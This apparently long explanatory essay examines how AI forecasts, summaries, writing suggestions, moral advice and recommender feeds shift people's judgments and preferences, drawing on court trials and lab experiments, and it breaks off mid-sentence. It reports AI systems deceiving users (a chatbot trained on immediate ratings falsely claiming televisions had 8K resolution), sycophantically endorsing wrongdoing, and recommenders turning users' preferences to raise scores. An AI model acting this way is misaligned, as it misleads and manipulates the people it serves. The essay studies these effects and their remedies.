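*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports an experiment with 340 judges who had experience of criminal sentencing. Each judge read a file about a man convicted of a drug offense and sentenced him to probation, jail or prison. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and whether the file included a risk assessment. The rest of the file was the same.

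Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the chances that the judges would send him to jail or prison:

| Defendant | No risk assessment | With risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The assessment reversed the direction of the disparity but barely changed the average of the two rates, which was about 53% with or without it. Anyone who looked only at overall incarceration would have concluded that the assessment had no effect.

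Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that poverty can make a defendant seem both less to blame for a past crime and more likely to commit another. On this account, the assessment drew the judges' attention away from blame and toward future crime. Dietrich and List's model allows for such a change. But Skeem and colleagues also suggest that stereotypes led judges to read the same score as a sign of greater danger when the defendant was poor, which would be a change in belief. As Green and Chen point out, the experiment measured only decisions, so it can't separate the two explanations.

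The researchers expected a weaker effect in real courtrooms. They had deliberately chosen a case in which either probation or incarceration would be reasonable, and real judges read fuller files and meet the people involved.

### Risk scores in real courts

The main field evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomized trial of an algorithmic risk score in a criminal court. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Court staff calculated it for every case, but gave the judge a printout of the scores and a bail recommendation only if the case number was even.

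Early data from 1,891 first hearings showed almost no difference:

| Judge's decision | No score (943 cases) | Score provided (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise to return | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |

Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, but little effect on racial differences. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), reports that the recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate.

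Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this trial together with studies of other courts and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. One meta-analysis they discuss, of 22 observational studies, did find less incarceration where courts used risk assessments, but it rated more than half of those studies as having a serious risk of bias.

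Judges often override the advice. In Virginia, where judges see risk scores at sentencing, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac projected that closer adherence to the algorithm would mainly have increased the relative incarceration rate of defendants under 23. Age was among the characteristics associated with sentences more lenient than the algorithm advised. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the recommendations' influence declined over time. The Virginia judges seem to have kept their own view of how much a defendant's youth should matter, despite seeing years of forecasts in which it had a different weight.

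In other places, decision-makers may barely have considered the forecast. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) examines a Pennsylvania sentencing tool that had no impact on sentences, according to the state sentencing commission's initial analysis. The paper attributes this to resistance from judges, changes the commission made to the tool after years of opposition, and problems getting the information to judges. If judges ignored the tool, this result isn't evidence of how a forecast affects someone who takes it seriously.

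### Why the laboratory and the courts may differ

A forecast's effect may really be smaller in court than in the online experiment. Online participants read only seven facts about a stranger, so one more number stood out. The judge in Dane County also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defense about the person's job and family. Judges have also decided many similar cases, while the online participants probably had to work out how much risk to accept as they went along. Psychologists would expect a preference people form during a task to be easier to influence than one they have applied for years.

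There is also reason to expect similar effects in judges. Green and Chen cite evidence that judges are as susceptible to framing as laypeople, and that judges who use risk scores show some of the same racial biases as participants in earlier online experiments.

However, the court trial measured decisions and not weights, and a change in weights can leave overall decisions unchanged. For example, if a government had tested the loan experiment's algorithm in a field trial and looked only at rejection rates, it would have found 22.1% without the forecast and 23.1% with it, and reported no significant effect. The sentencing experiment would also have appeared to find no effect if the researchers had ignored the defendant's income.

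The trial was also too small to detect a modest change. The number of cases implies a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points for the share of defendants released on a signature. The trial could easily have missed an effect the size of the one in the online experiment, where the forecast lowered the average chance of jail by 2.4 points.

A lasting preference shift would be even harder to detect with this design. The last digit of the case number determined whether the judge saw a score, so the same judge saw scores in about half of the cases. If months of reading risk scores had made the judge more concerned about risk in general, the change would have affected both groups of cases, and comparing them would not have revealed it. To find such a shift, researchers would have to give scores to some judges and not to others, then compare the two groups on cases without scores.

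They would also need risk estimates from other people who had read the same files. That is difficult when judges rely on information that nobody records. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that in a second randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Utah, researchers could see all the information the judges had when they decided. Researchers could give files like these to a separate group of judges and ask them to estimate the risks, as the online experiment did with laypeople.

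The court studies are good evidence that these scores haven't transformed bail and sentencing, but much weaker evidence that they haven't changed how much weight judges give to different considerations.

### Predicted ratings of shows, jokes and songs

Recommender systems, such as those that suggest films, forecast how much a person will like something and show the prediction as a number of stars. Unlike a forecast of risk, which describes what will happen, this is a forecast of the person's own valuation. Researchers can therefore test its influence by altering the number of stars and then asking the person for a rating.

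*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments of this kind, two with television shows and one with jokes. In the first, everyone watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy. The researchers told some participants that a recommender system predicted they would give it 1.5 stars out of 5, and told others that the prediction was 4.5. They had made up both figures. In the second, they altered the predictions of a working system. In the joke experiment, each person saw predictions that the researchers had altered by different amounts.

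People's ratings moved toward the prediction even though they had just watched the show or read the joke. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) summarizes these and later experiments. For each star that the researchers added to or took from a prediction, ratings shifted by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. Someone who would otherwise have given a show 3 stars would give it about 3.35 after seeing a prediction that was one star too high. The researchers found the same effect with films and songs.

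The effect resembles anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their answer toward it. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people estimated the percentage of African countries that belonged to the United Nations. Those who first had to say whether it was more or less than 65% gave higher estimates than those who were asked about a lower percentage. Even a number that people know to be random can have this effect. With predicted ratings, however, the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so the researchers concluded that it wasn't purely numerical. Some participants in the television experiment had read that the system was in an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative.

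Seeing a prediction made for them individually influenced people's ratings of jokes about as much as seeing the average of other people's ratings. Seeing both had no larger effect than seeing either one alone.

This influence makes a system look more accurate than it is. In the 3-star example, the system's prediction was one star too high, but the person's reported rating was only 0.65 stars below it. If the system learns from that rating, an error that it partly caused will count as evidence about the person's taste. Repeating the process for the same show would gradually correct the error, because a new prediction of 3.35 would lead to a rating of about 3.12, and the next to about 3.04. But people seldom rate the same show many times, and the system may already have used the first rating to predict how they will rate other shows.

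The same problem affects an AI that learns values by asking people to rate outcomes. The television and joke experiments suggest that a forecast can influence these ratings even if the AI waits until people have experienced the outcome, as long as they remember how much it expected them to like it.

### A changed preference or a changed report

A person who gives a show 3.35 stars instead of 3 may have enjoyed it more, or may have enjoyed it just as much and changed only how they turned their enjoyment into a number. Nobody knows exactly what separates a 3-star show from a 4-star one, and a prediction of 4 suggests how others use the scale.

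To test whether the effect went beyond ratings, Adomavicius and colleagues sold songs to participants, who named their own price between 0 and 99 cents. Each additional star in the displayed prediction raised the price people were willing to pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample of the song first. Participants were spending real money, so they had a reason to answer carefully. And because they saw stars but answered in cents, they couldn't have simply copied the displayed number.

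Willingness to pay still doesn't prove that people liked the songs more. Someone who hears a song once can't be sure how they will feel about it after ten plays, so they might reasonably take a high prediction as information about that and pay more because they expect to enjoy the song more in the future. People also make up these prices on the spot, and most of us would find it hard to justify ours to the nearest 10 cents.

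The strongest evidence that forecasts change what people report, rather than what they like, comes from lists of recommendations. When participants saw recommended items with predicted ratings, their own ratings were biased toward the predictions, as usual. When the same kind of list had no predicted ratings, there was no discernible bias. If people came to like an item because a system expected them to, the list alone should have had some effect. The bias seems to depend on seeing a number, which is easier to explain if the number influences how people answer.

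The researchers could compare items they called recommendations with items they didn't, but not with items the system expected people to dislike, because no real service would show a list of those. This makes an effect harder to see than in the usual experiments, which compare high predictions with low ones.

A better test would track what people listen to afterwards. If a high prediction had changed what they liked, and not only the answer they gave, they would play the song more than other people did over the following month and choose it over other songs when no ratings were visible. Adomavicius and colleagues write that researchers have mostly studied immediate effects and done little to find out whether they last a day, a week or a month. So far, these experiments show that forecasts distort the data from which an AI learns people's preferences, which is a problem whether or not the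 preferences themselves have changed.

Suppose an AI tells residents of the river town that people like them will rate relocation 4 out of 5, and the town then asks for their ratings. If they respond as participants did to shows and jokes, residents who would have answered 3 will answer 3.35, and the town will overestimate support for the plan. The families who move will find out how they really feel about it only after they have moved.

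### Displays that weaken the influence

*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), by Adomavicius and the same co-authors, compared seven ways of displaying a predicted rating. None eliminated the bias, but graphical displays produced less of it than equivalent numbers, at least when people answered with a number of stars. The paper found consistent evidence that a prediction has more influence when it has the same format as the answer, but only partial evidence that people process pictures differently from numbers.

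One remedy is to show the recommendation without the predicted rating, since lists without ratings caused no detectable bias. Similarly, when an AI predicts residents' opinions, a town can wait to publish the prediction until residents have given their own. It can't withhold a forecast of an outcome, such as the chance of a flood, because the council needs that number to choose a plan, so it can only change how the number is displayed.

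Another approach is to correct the ratings afterward, which *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* explores with an algorithm that adjusts ratings already known to be biased. The idea is easy to see with a simplified formula. If everyone moves 35% of the way from their own rating toward the prediction, then

own rating = (reported rating − 0.35 × prediction) / 0.65

Someone who saw a prediction of 4 and reported 3.35 would have given (3.35 − 1.4) / 0.65 = 3 stars without it. Because the 35% is an average, the formula would correct some people too much and others too little. Using it also means assuming that a person's rating without the prediction is the right one. That is reasonable for a joke, but it would be a mistake if the prediction had helped the person notice something worth liking.

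### Judging before seeing the forecast

People could also record their own judgment before they see a forecast. Green and Chen tried this in an earlier experiment on risk estimates, and participants' final estimates became slightly more accurate and fair. Neither explaining the algorithm's forecast nor giving participants feedback on their performance improved the estimates. That experiment tested only predictions, and in their 2021 paper Green and Chen leave open whether any method can stop forecasts from changing how people weigh risk.

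The earlier result doesn't directly apply to valuations, because a first estimate and a first valuation have different uses. An estimate made without help contains information that the algorithm may lack, so combining it with the algorithm's estimate can be more accurate than using either alone. A valuation given in advance records what someone thought before the forecast could influence them. This record is useful even if they later change their mind, because they can compare their new view with it and notice the change.

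A council could first write down its weights for flooded and relocated homes. After the AI gave its forecast, a calculator would work out which plan had the smaller expected loss. The council could still overrule the result, but it would have to say which weight it had changed and why. Someone who had learned about mold in the walls could give that as a reason, while someone who only felt more worried about floods would notice that they had no new fact to cite.

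The online experiment offers some support for this procedure, because participants who saw forecasts gave the same priorities as everyone else even though they decided differently. If a program had applied their stated priorities to the cases, the forecasts might not have changed how much risk counted. But dividing 100 points among four considerations is much vaguer than stating how many defaults are worth one repaired home, and participants assigned the points after deciding. More precise weights might be as easy to influence as the decisions were.

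Asking people for their weights before they see a forecast can also change those weights, which is the problem it is meant to prevent. Green and Chen kept their estimators and deciders apart because they expected a question about risk to make people think more about risk. Similarly, a council that has to put a number on a flooded home may think more about floods before it has seen any forecast. An experiment could measure this by asking some people for their weights before the forecast, some only after it, and some without ever showing them one. If the people who answered first gave the same weights as those who never saw a forecast, and kept to them when they made a decision, the procedure would have protected their judgment from the forecast. If their weights were higher than those implied by the choices of a group who had never had to think about floods, the question itself would have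 raised them.

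## Training and persuasion experiments with language models

The algorithms in the bail and loan experiments gave people a number and were not trained on how people reacted to it. Language models write their forecasts in sentences, and developers often train them on people's reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings.

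When people rate advice before acting on it, their ratings depend on what they expect to happen, and that expectation comes partly from the advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on such ratings teaches models to raise people's hopes instead of helping them.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues separate the conversation from the period afterward, when the person acts and lives with the results. The person's utility is the sum of the rewards in that later period, with distant rewards counting for less. Each reward depends on what happens and on the person's preferences, θ. Let EU(s, z; θ) be the expected utility of someone who leaves the conversation in state of mind z while the world is in state s. Then

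foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b( · | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from w

Here b is the distribution describing what the person believes about the world after the conversation, and w is the distribution from a world model, a separate system that simulates what would happen. In both formulas, z affects what the person does next. In the first, z also affects how good the person expects the result to be, so an AI can raise the foresight value just by making the person more optimistic.

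Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. In Liang and colleagues' scoring, a suitable purchase at the lowest price is worth 1, an unsuitable purchase −1, and no purchase 0. A chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest set has 8K, and the shopper is 90% sure this is true and buys it. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot had told the truth, the shopper would have bought nothing, and both values would be 0. The shopper would therefore rate the lie above the truth at the time of purchase, but below it after the television arrives.

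Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulate what the person would do and what would follow, and show this to the rater. The rater then gives a hindsight rating, which is a rating made after seeing the real or simulated outcome. They argue that the simulation can help even if it contains mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the person. Training therefore doesn't reward the chatbot for making them worse.

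The simulation does have to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N steps, its estimate of the difference in utility between two ways of behaving is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount applied at each step, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A television's resolution is clear on the first day, but a levee may stand for decades before anyone knows whether it was a good choice.

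### The shopping task

In the main test, a chatbot advised a customer on three products from one of ten categories, such as laptops or refrigerators. Each product had a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see all the features, so the customer had to ask about them. Sometimes even the chatbot's information left a feature unspecified.

Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as the chatbot. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, rated the service and simulated the outcomes. It compared pairs of conversations, either right after the customer's decision or after receiving the simulated outcome of the purchase. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice.

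They measured success by true utility, which uses the scores in the television example with one addition. A customer who buys a suitable product earns the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid, so someone who pays $1,500 when a suitable set costs $1,000 scores 0.67. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
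|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings made simulated customers more satisfied but their purchases worse. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that none of the products did. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern. The third row supports the argument about mistakes, because the small model simulated outcomes less accurately but still produced most of the benefit.

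### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. They assigned half to a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings and half to one trained on hindsight ratings. Each person received a product requirement, asked the model about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

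| Measure | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were nearly equal, so a company that looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Once people knew the outcome, the standard chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the hindsight-trained chatbot's hardly changed. On average, the standard chatbot left people worse off than if they had bought nothing (a score of 0). People advised by the hindsight-trained chatbot made choices that fit their requirements much better. Immediate ratings were correlated with true utility only for the hindsight-trained chatbot.

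This is good evidence that training a model on raters' expectations can teach it to distort those expectations, and that showing raters the outcome can largely correct the problem. But the task was easy for the method, because the researchers supplied the requirement and a single fact settled whether a product met it.

### Preferences that cannot change

The same θ appears in the foresight and hindsight values, so the model can represent a conversation that changes what people believe and do, but not one that changes what they want. In the experiments, a shopper who needed 8K resolution still needed it afterward. Hindsight training therefore repairs distorted expectations, but the study doesn't test how it would handle changed values.

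In the river town, hindsight ratings would discourage an AI from exaggerating the chance of a flood. If the AI announced a 20% chance instead of 10%, the council would relocate the homes even though the levee was the better plan. Over many simulations, raters with the old weights would prefer the results of an honest report.

Training on hindsight ratings would not discourage the accurate but vivid description that raises the weight given to a flooded home from 1 to 2. The rater compares two conversations, and so reads both reports before choosing. With the new weight, the rater prefers relocation and chooses the vivid report, even though relocation is the worse plan by the weights the council held before it asked.

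The simulated outcome is also an AI forecast, and someone has to describe it. "The television does not have 8K resolution" leaves little room for choice, but a simulated flood could be described in a line of figures or a page about mold. If the world model draws outcomes at random, a rater judging the levee will see a dry town nine times in ten and a hundred flooded homes the tenth time. Seeing that one flood might change how the rater weighs the outcomes, just as crashing a simulated car might change how people rate clips of driving. The description can influence the rater even though the chatbot doesn't write it and so has no incentive to influence the rater through it. If developers trained the world model on the same ratings, the world model would have that incentive.

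Using a language model as the rater makes it easier to hold preferences fixed, but models can react to wording differently than people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared people with models that simulated them. It found that the wording of a topic had no significant effect on how much people changed their beliefs on any topic, but did affect three of the models on at least one topic. One of the three, Llama-3.3-70B, is closely related to the model that Liang and colleagues used as a rater.

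*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested models' own choices between a safe option and a gamble. Even when the models could look up more information, changing the wording from gains to losses shifted how often two of them chose the safe option by 28 to 66 percentage points. Other researchers had found reasoning models largely insensitive to such wording, so the effect of a described outcome may depend on which model does the rating.

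### Summaries that change the tone

The shopping study was about beliefs. Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured opinions, moral judgments and intentions. Their results could reflect a change in people's beliefs, a change in how they weighed considerations in that one decision, or a lasting change in their values that also affects other decisions.

A summary is the simplest case, because the model doesn't have to give advice. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarize product reviews and news interviews. Another model then labeled each original and its summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases. One reviewer praised a tablet's price, apps, speed and light weight, then listed its faults and decided to return it. GPT-3.5's summary kept most of the faults but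 left out much of the praise, which changed the label from neutral to negative.

Most of the changes were small. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives details for four models. In summaries of product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Changes from positive to negative and from negative to positive each occurred in at most about 2% of cases. The models were small or are now several generations old, so rates may differ for current models.

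To test whether such changes affect readers, the researchers asked 70 people to read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 84% of those who read summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 60%, not the 32% stated in the paper's abstract. The researchers deliberately chose summaries that drastically changed the tone of the reviews, so the result reflects how much the worst summaries can influence readers, not the effect of a typical one. They measured intentions to buy immediately after reading and did not follow up later.

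This is mainly a changed belief. Someone who reads a summary that omits the complaints about a headset has a mistaken idea of the headset, which the full review would correct. The result shows that models trained to be helpful select facts in ways that change decisions, even when nobody has asked them to persuade anyone. It doesn't show that the equation behind the split fails, because the summary and the full review convey different forecasts.

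The direction of the slant can vary. Quan and colleagues, in *Soft Deception by Design*, found that AI summaries of hotel reviews sounded more positive than the reviews, especially for low-quality hotels. They did not measure the effect on readers. Slants are also hard to correct. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, and none worked for every model and problem. Making negative words less likely was the best remedy for changes of tone in one model's review summaries. It reduced the changes from 14.5% to 13.6%, but the share of summaries that relied too heavily on the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%.

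### Suggestions while people write

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues studied suggestions that appear while a person is writing. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized tests in education. One group wrote without help. A second group saw phrases from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favor testing, and could press a key to add them. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

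*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who saw an AI's suggestions while writing ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. The suggestions also had more effect than a list did.

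In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the AI again moved toward its position, while the opinions of people who wrote without it did not change.

Part of the shift was probably a change in belief, because the suggestions contained claims that some readers may not have known. One suggestion, quoted in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, was that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. But new arguments don't easily explain why the suggestions had more effect than a list of arguments. The extra effect looks more like a change in how much weight people gave to different considerations, unless they paid closer attention to the suggestions.

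Williams-Ceci described several possible mechanisms to Dolan. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written. They may instead have worked out their opinions from what they had written, which would make those opinions constructed preferences. The AI's arguments may also have come to mind more easily when people answered the survey, an effect that could fade within hours. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so they don't show that people's values changed.

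The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterward, but neither group's opinions shifted less. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. These results are discouraging for a council that hopes to protect itself by remembering that its AI could have chosen other descriptions.

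The researchers deliberately biased these assistants, while an honest forecaster would not favor a policy. But this is a difference of degree, because any assistant has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to present, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out. An AI helping a council member draft a statement on the levee could suggest a sentence about flooded kitchens or one about separated neighbors, and both could be true.

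### Moral advice with and without reasons

In a moral dilemma, an experimenter can state all the consequences, which leaves less room for changed beliefs. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used the problem of whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each of 1,269 people read advice for or against pushing. It came with an argument or without one, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. These are the percentages who judged it right to push the stranger:

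| Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The gap between the two kinds of advice was 43 to 59 percentage points. Neither the argument nor the stated source made a statistically significant difference. Every group received advice, so the experiment can't show how far each kind of advice moved people from their own view.

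All participants knew that either one person or five would die, so a changed belief about the outcome can't explain much of the gap. At most, they changed how they weighed five lives against a prohibition on killing. But a recommendation without an argument gives no reason to weigh anything differently, and Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, participants changed their answer without changing how much either consideration mattered to them. They gave only one judgment, immediately after the advice, so the experiment can't show which of these happened.

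Here people followed the AI's advice just as often when it came without arguments, so requiring a forecaster to explain its recommendations may not keep people from following ones they would find unconvincing. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction with generative artificial intelligence* reports a similar pattern for beliefs about what men and women are like. An AI's slanted recommendations could strengthen or reverse people's gender stereotypes, and the effect was about as large without a written explanation as with one.

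### Conversations that change moral views

*Robots in the moral loop* observes that most research on moral advice from machines has used brief encounters and dilemmas with two options. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used two-option dilemmas, but with much longer encounters. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing a person, and the other argued for whatever would produce the most well-being overall.

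In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. The discussions took about 49 exchanges per person. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

Lyu and colleagues used a method that separately measures two moral inclinations, to judge by consequences and to follow rules. Someone guided by consequences accepts a harmful act only when it does more good than harm, while someone guided by a rule rejects it even then. The method can therefore show whether a chatbot strengthened one inclination without weakening the other.

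The chatbot that argued from rules strengthened people's inclination to follow rules and had no significant effect on their concern for consequences. The other chatbot did the reverse. Measured in standard deviations, the differences between the groups were:

| Inclination | After the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| To follow rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| To weigh consequences | 0.98 | 0.73 |

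Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. That description fits the inclination to weigh consequences, where the drop within the group was not statistically significant. But the difference in rule-following shrank by about two-fifths. Both effects were still detectable.

The study had no group that judged the dilemmas without talking to a chatbot. Practice is still an unlikely explanation for the changes, since both groups judged the same dilemmas the same number of times and moved in different directions. A more serious concern is that the researchers tested people on the same dilemmas they had discussed with the chatbot. Two weeks later, people may have remembered their answers or the chatbot's arguments about those particular cases.

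A second study partly addressed this by asking about social and political policies, and Lyu and colleagues report that the changes in moral inclination carried over to people's views of those policies. An effect that lasts two weeks is hard to dismiss as deference to a chatbot, and together with the effect on policy views it comes close to a changed value. But these findings come from separate studies, so it would take another experiment to show that the changed policy views also lasted.

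These chatbots made moral arguments, which an AI that only forecasts would not do. The study shows that a language model can change people's values, but not that an accurate forecast does. It does not settle whether the change was bad, since people may have heard a consideration they had neglected and decided it was important. Conversation can also correct people's beliefs, as the split is meant to allow. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that discussions with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

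### Advice that takes the user's side

A model can also influence people by agreeing with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or endorse their actions too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The models endorsed the writer's behavior in 51% of the cases where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

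The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

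| Experiment | Change in feeling right | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varied tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varied source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the difference between people who received endorsement and people who received criticism. There was no neutral reply, so part of the difference may be due to criticism making people more willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read neutral replies as approval. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people had their own memories to rely on, than for imagined ones.

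A warm, humanlike tone had no significant effect on either judgment, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a person instead of an AI. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

Feeling right combines beliefs about what happened with a moral judgment about it. Willingness to apologize depends both on those beliefs and on how much the relationship matters compared with winning the argument. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. A reader could therefore misunderstand how the other person felt, which is a changed belief, or understand it but give it less thought, which is a changed weight. The experiments didn't measure these changes separately. They also measured feeling right and willingness to apologize right after the reply, so they provide no evidence of a changed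 value.

Which facts are included seems to matter more here than how they are worded. A council's AI could have a similar effect if its reports left out the families who would have to move, however dryly it described everything else.

Developers also have a reason to keep models sycophantic, because participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Cheng and colleagues infer that training on users' immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models toward appeasing users.

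Hindsight ratings would reduce this incentive if people came to regret the advice, as Liang and colleagues' shoppers regretted their purchases. A simulation might show a user that a friend stopped calling after the user refused to apologize. A shopper who needs 8K resolution can tell when they have bought the wrong television, but a user convinced by the AI that they were right may blame the friend for the lost friendship and still rate the advice highly in hindsight. The simulated outcome would lower the rating only if the user still cared about the friendship as much as before the conversation.

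## Recommender systems: simulated users and field experiments

Recommender systems learned from people's reactions long before chatbots did. Billions of people use social media platforms, which choose posts largely by predicting which ones will bring views, clicks and other engagement (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*). These platforms are the largest deployed systems that predict what people will value and then affect it, so their feeds are an obvious place to check whether training on people's reactions changes what people value.

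A feed is only partly comparable to a forecaster, because it selects content and seldom states a forecast. It predicts that someone will click on a post, then shows the post without the prediction. The equivalent in the river town would be an AI that picked 5 of its 30 facts about a flood for the council to read but never mentioned the 10% chance. Studies of feeds are therefore better evidence about the selection of facts than about the wording of a forecast.

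### A simulated cohort of users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that designers estimate how a recommender would change its users' preferences before they release it. The designers could then train it to avoid changes they have no reason to trust.

In the model, a list of numbers, uₜ, describes a user's preferences at time t, and a list of the same length, xₜ, describes a post. The value of the post to the user is

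r = uₜ · xₜ

which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. In the experiments, a preference is a direction on a circle. If we draw preferences and posts as arrows of length 1, r is the cosine of the angle between them. A post at 270° is worth 1 to a user at 270° but −0.77 to a user at 130°. A recommender can therefore raise its score either by finding a better post or by turning the user.

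The simulated users' preferences all started near 130°. At each step, a user saw a selection of posts, chose one (usually a good match) and then adjusted their preferences. The adjustment followed an economic theory in which people drift toward preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues also made users' choices less random near 80° and 270°, so a recommender could gain by moving users there.

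A real recommender can record what people choose but not what they prefer. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. The network estimates a user's next preferences from their past choices, and an assumed rule converts that estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network when the prediction is wrong. To estimate how a new recommender would affect users, the designer lets it pick posts for users simulated by the network, adds their choices to their histories, and repeats.

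The designer also has to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good changes. They list a few "safe shifts" and treat large departures from them as suspect. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw randomly chosen posts, which they call the natural preference shift. The distance between the preferences a recommender produces and the safe ones is

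D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the post the user chose, uₜ is what the user preferred by then, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what the user would have preferred under the safe shift. The distance is large if users like what they choose only because their preferences have changed. The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of three scores for the same posts, based on the user's current, initial and natural preferences respectively.

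When the researchers trained and tested the systems with the true rules of the simulation, the average totals were:

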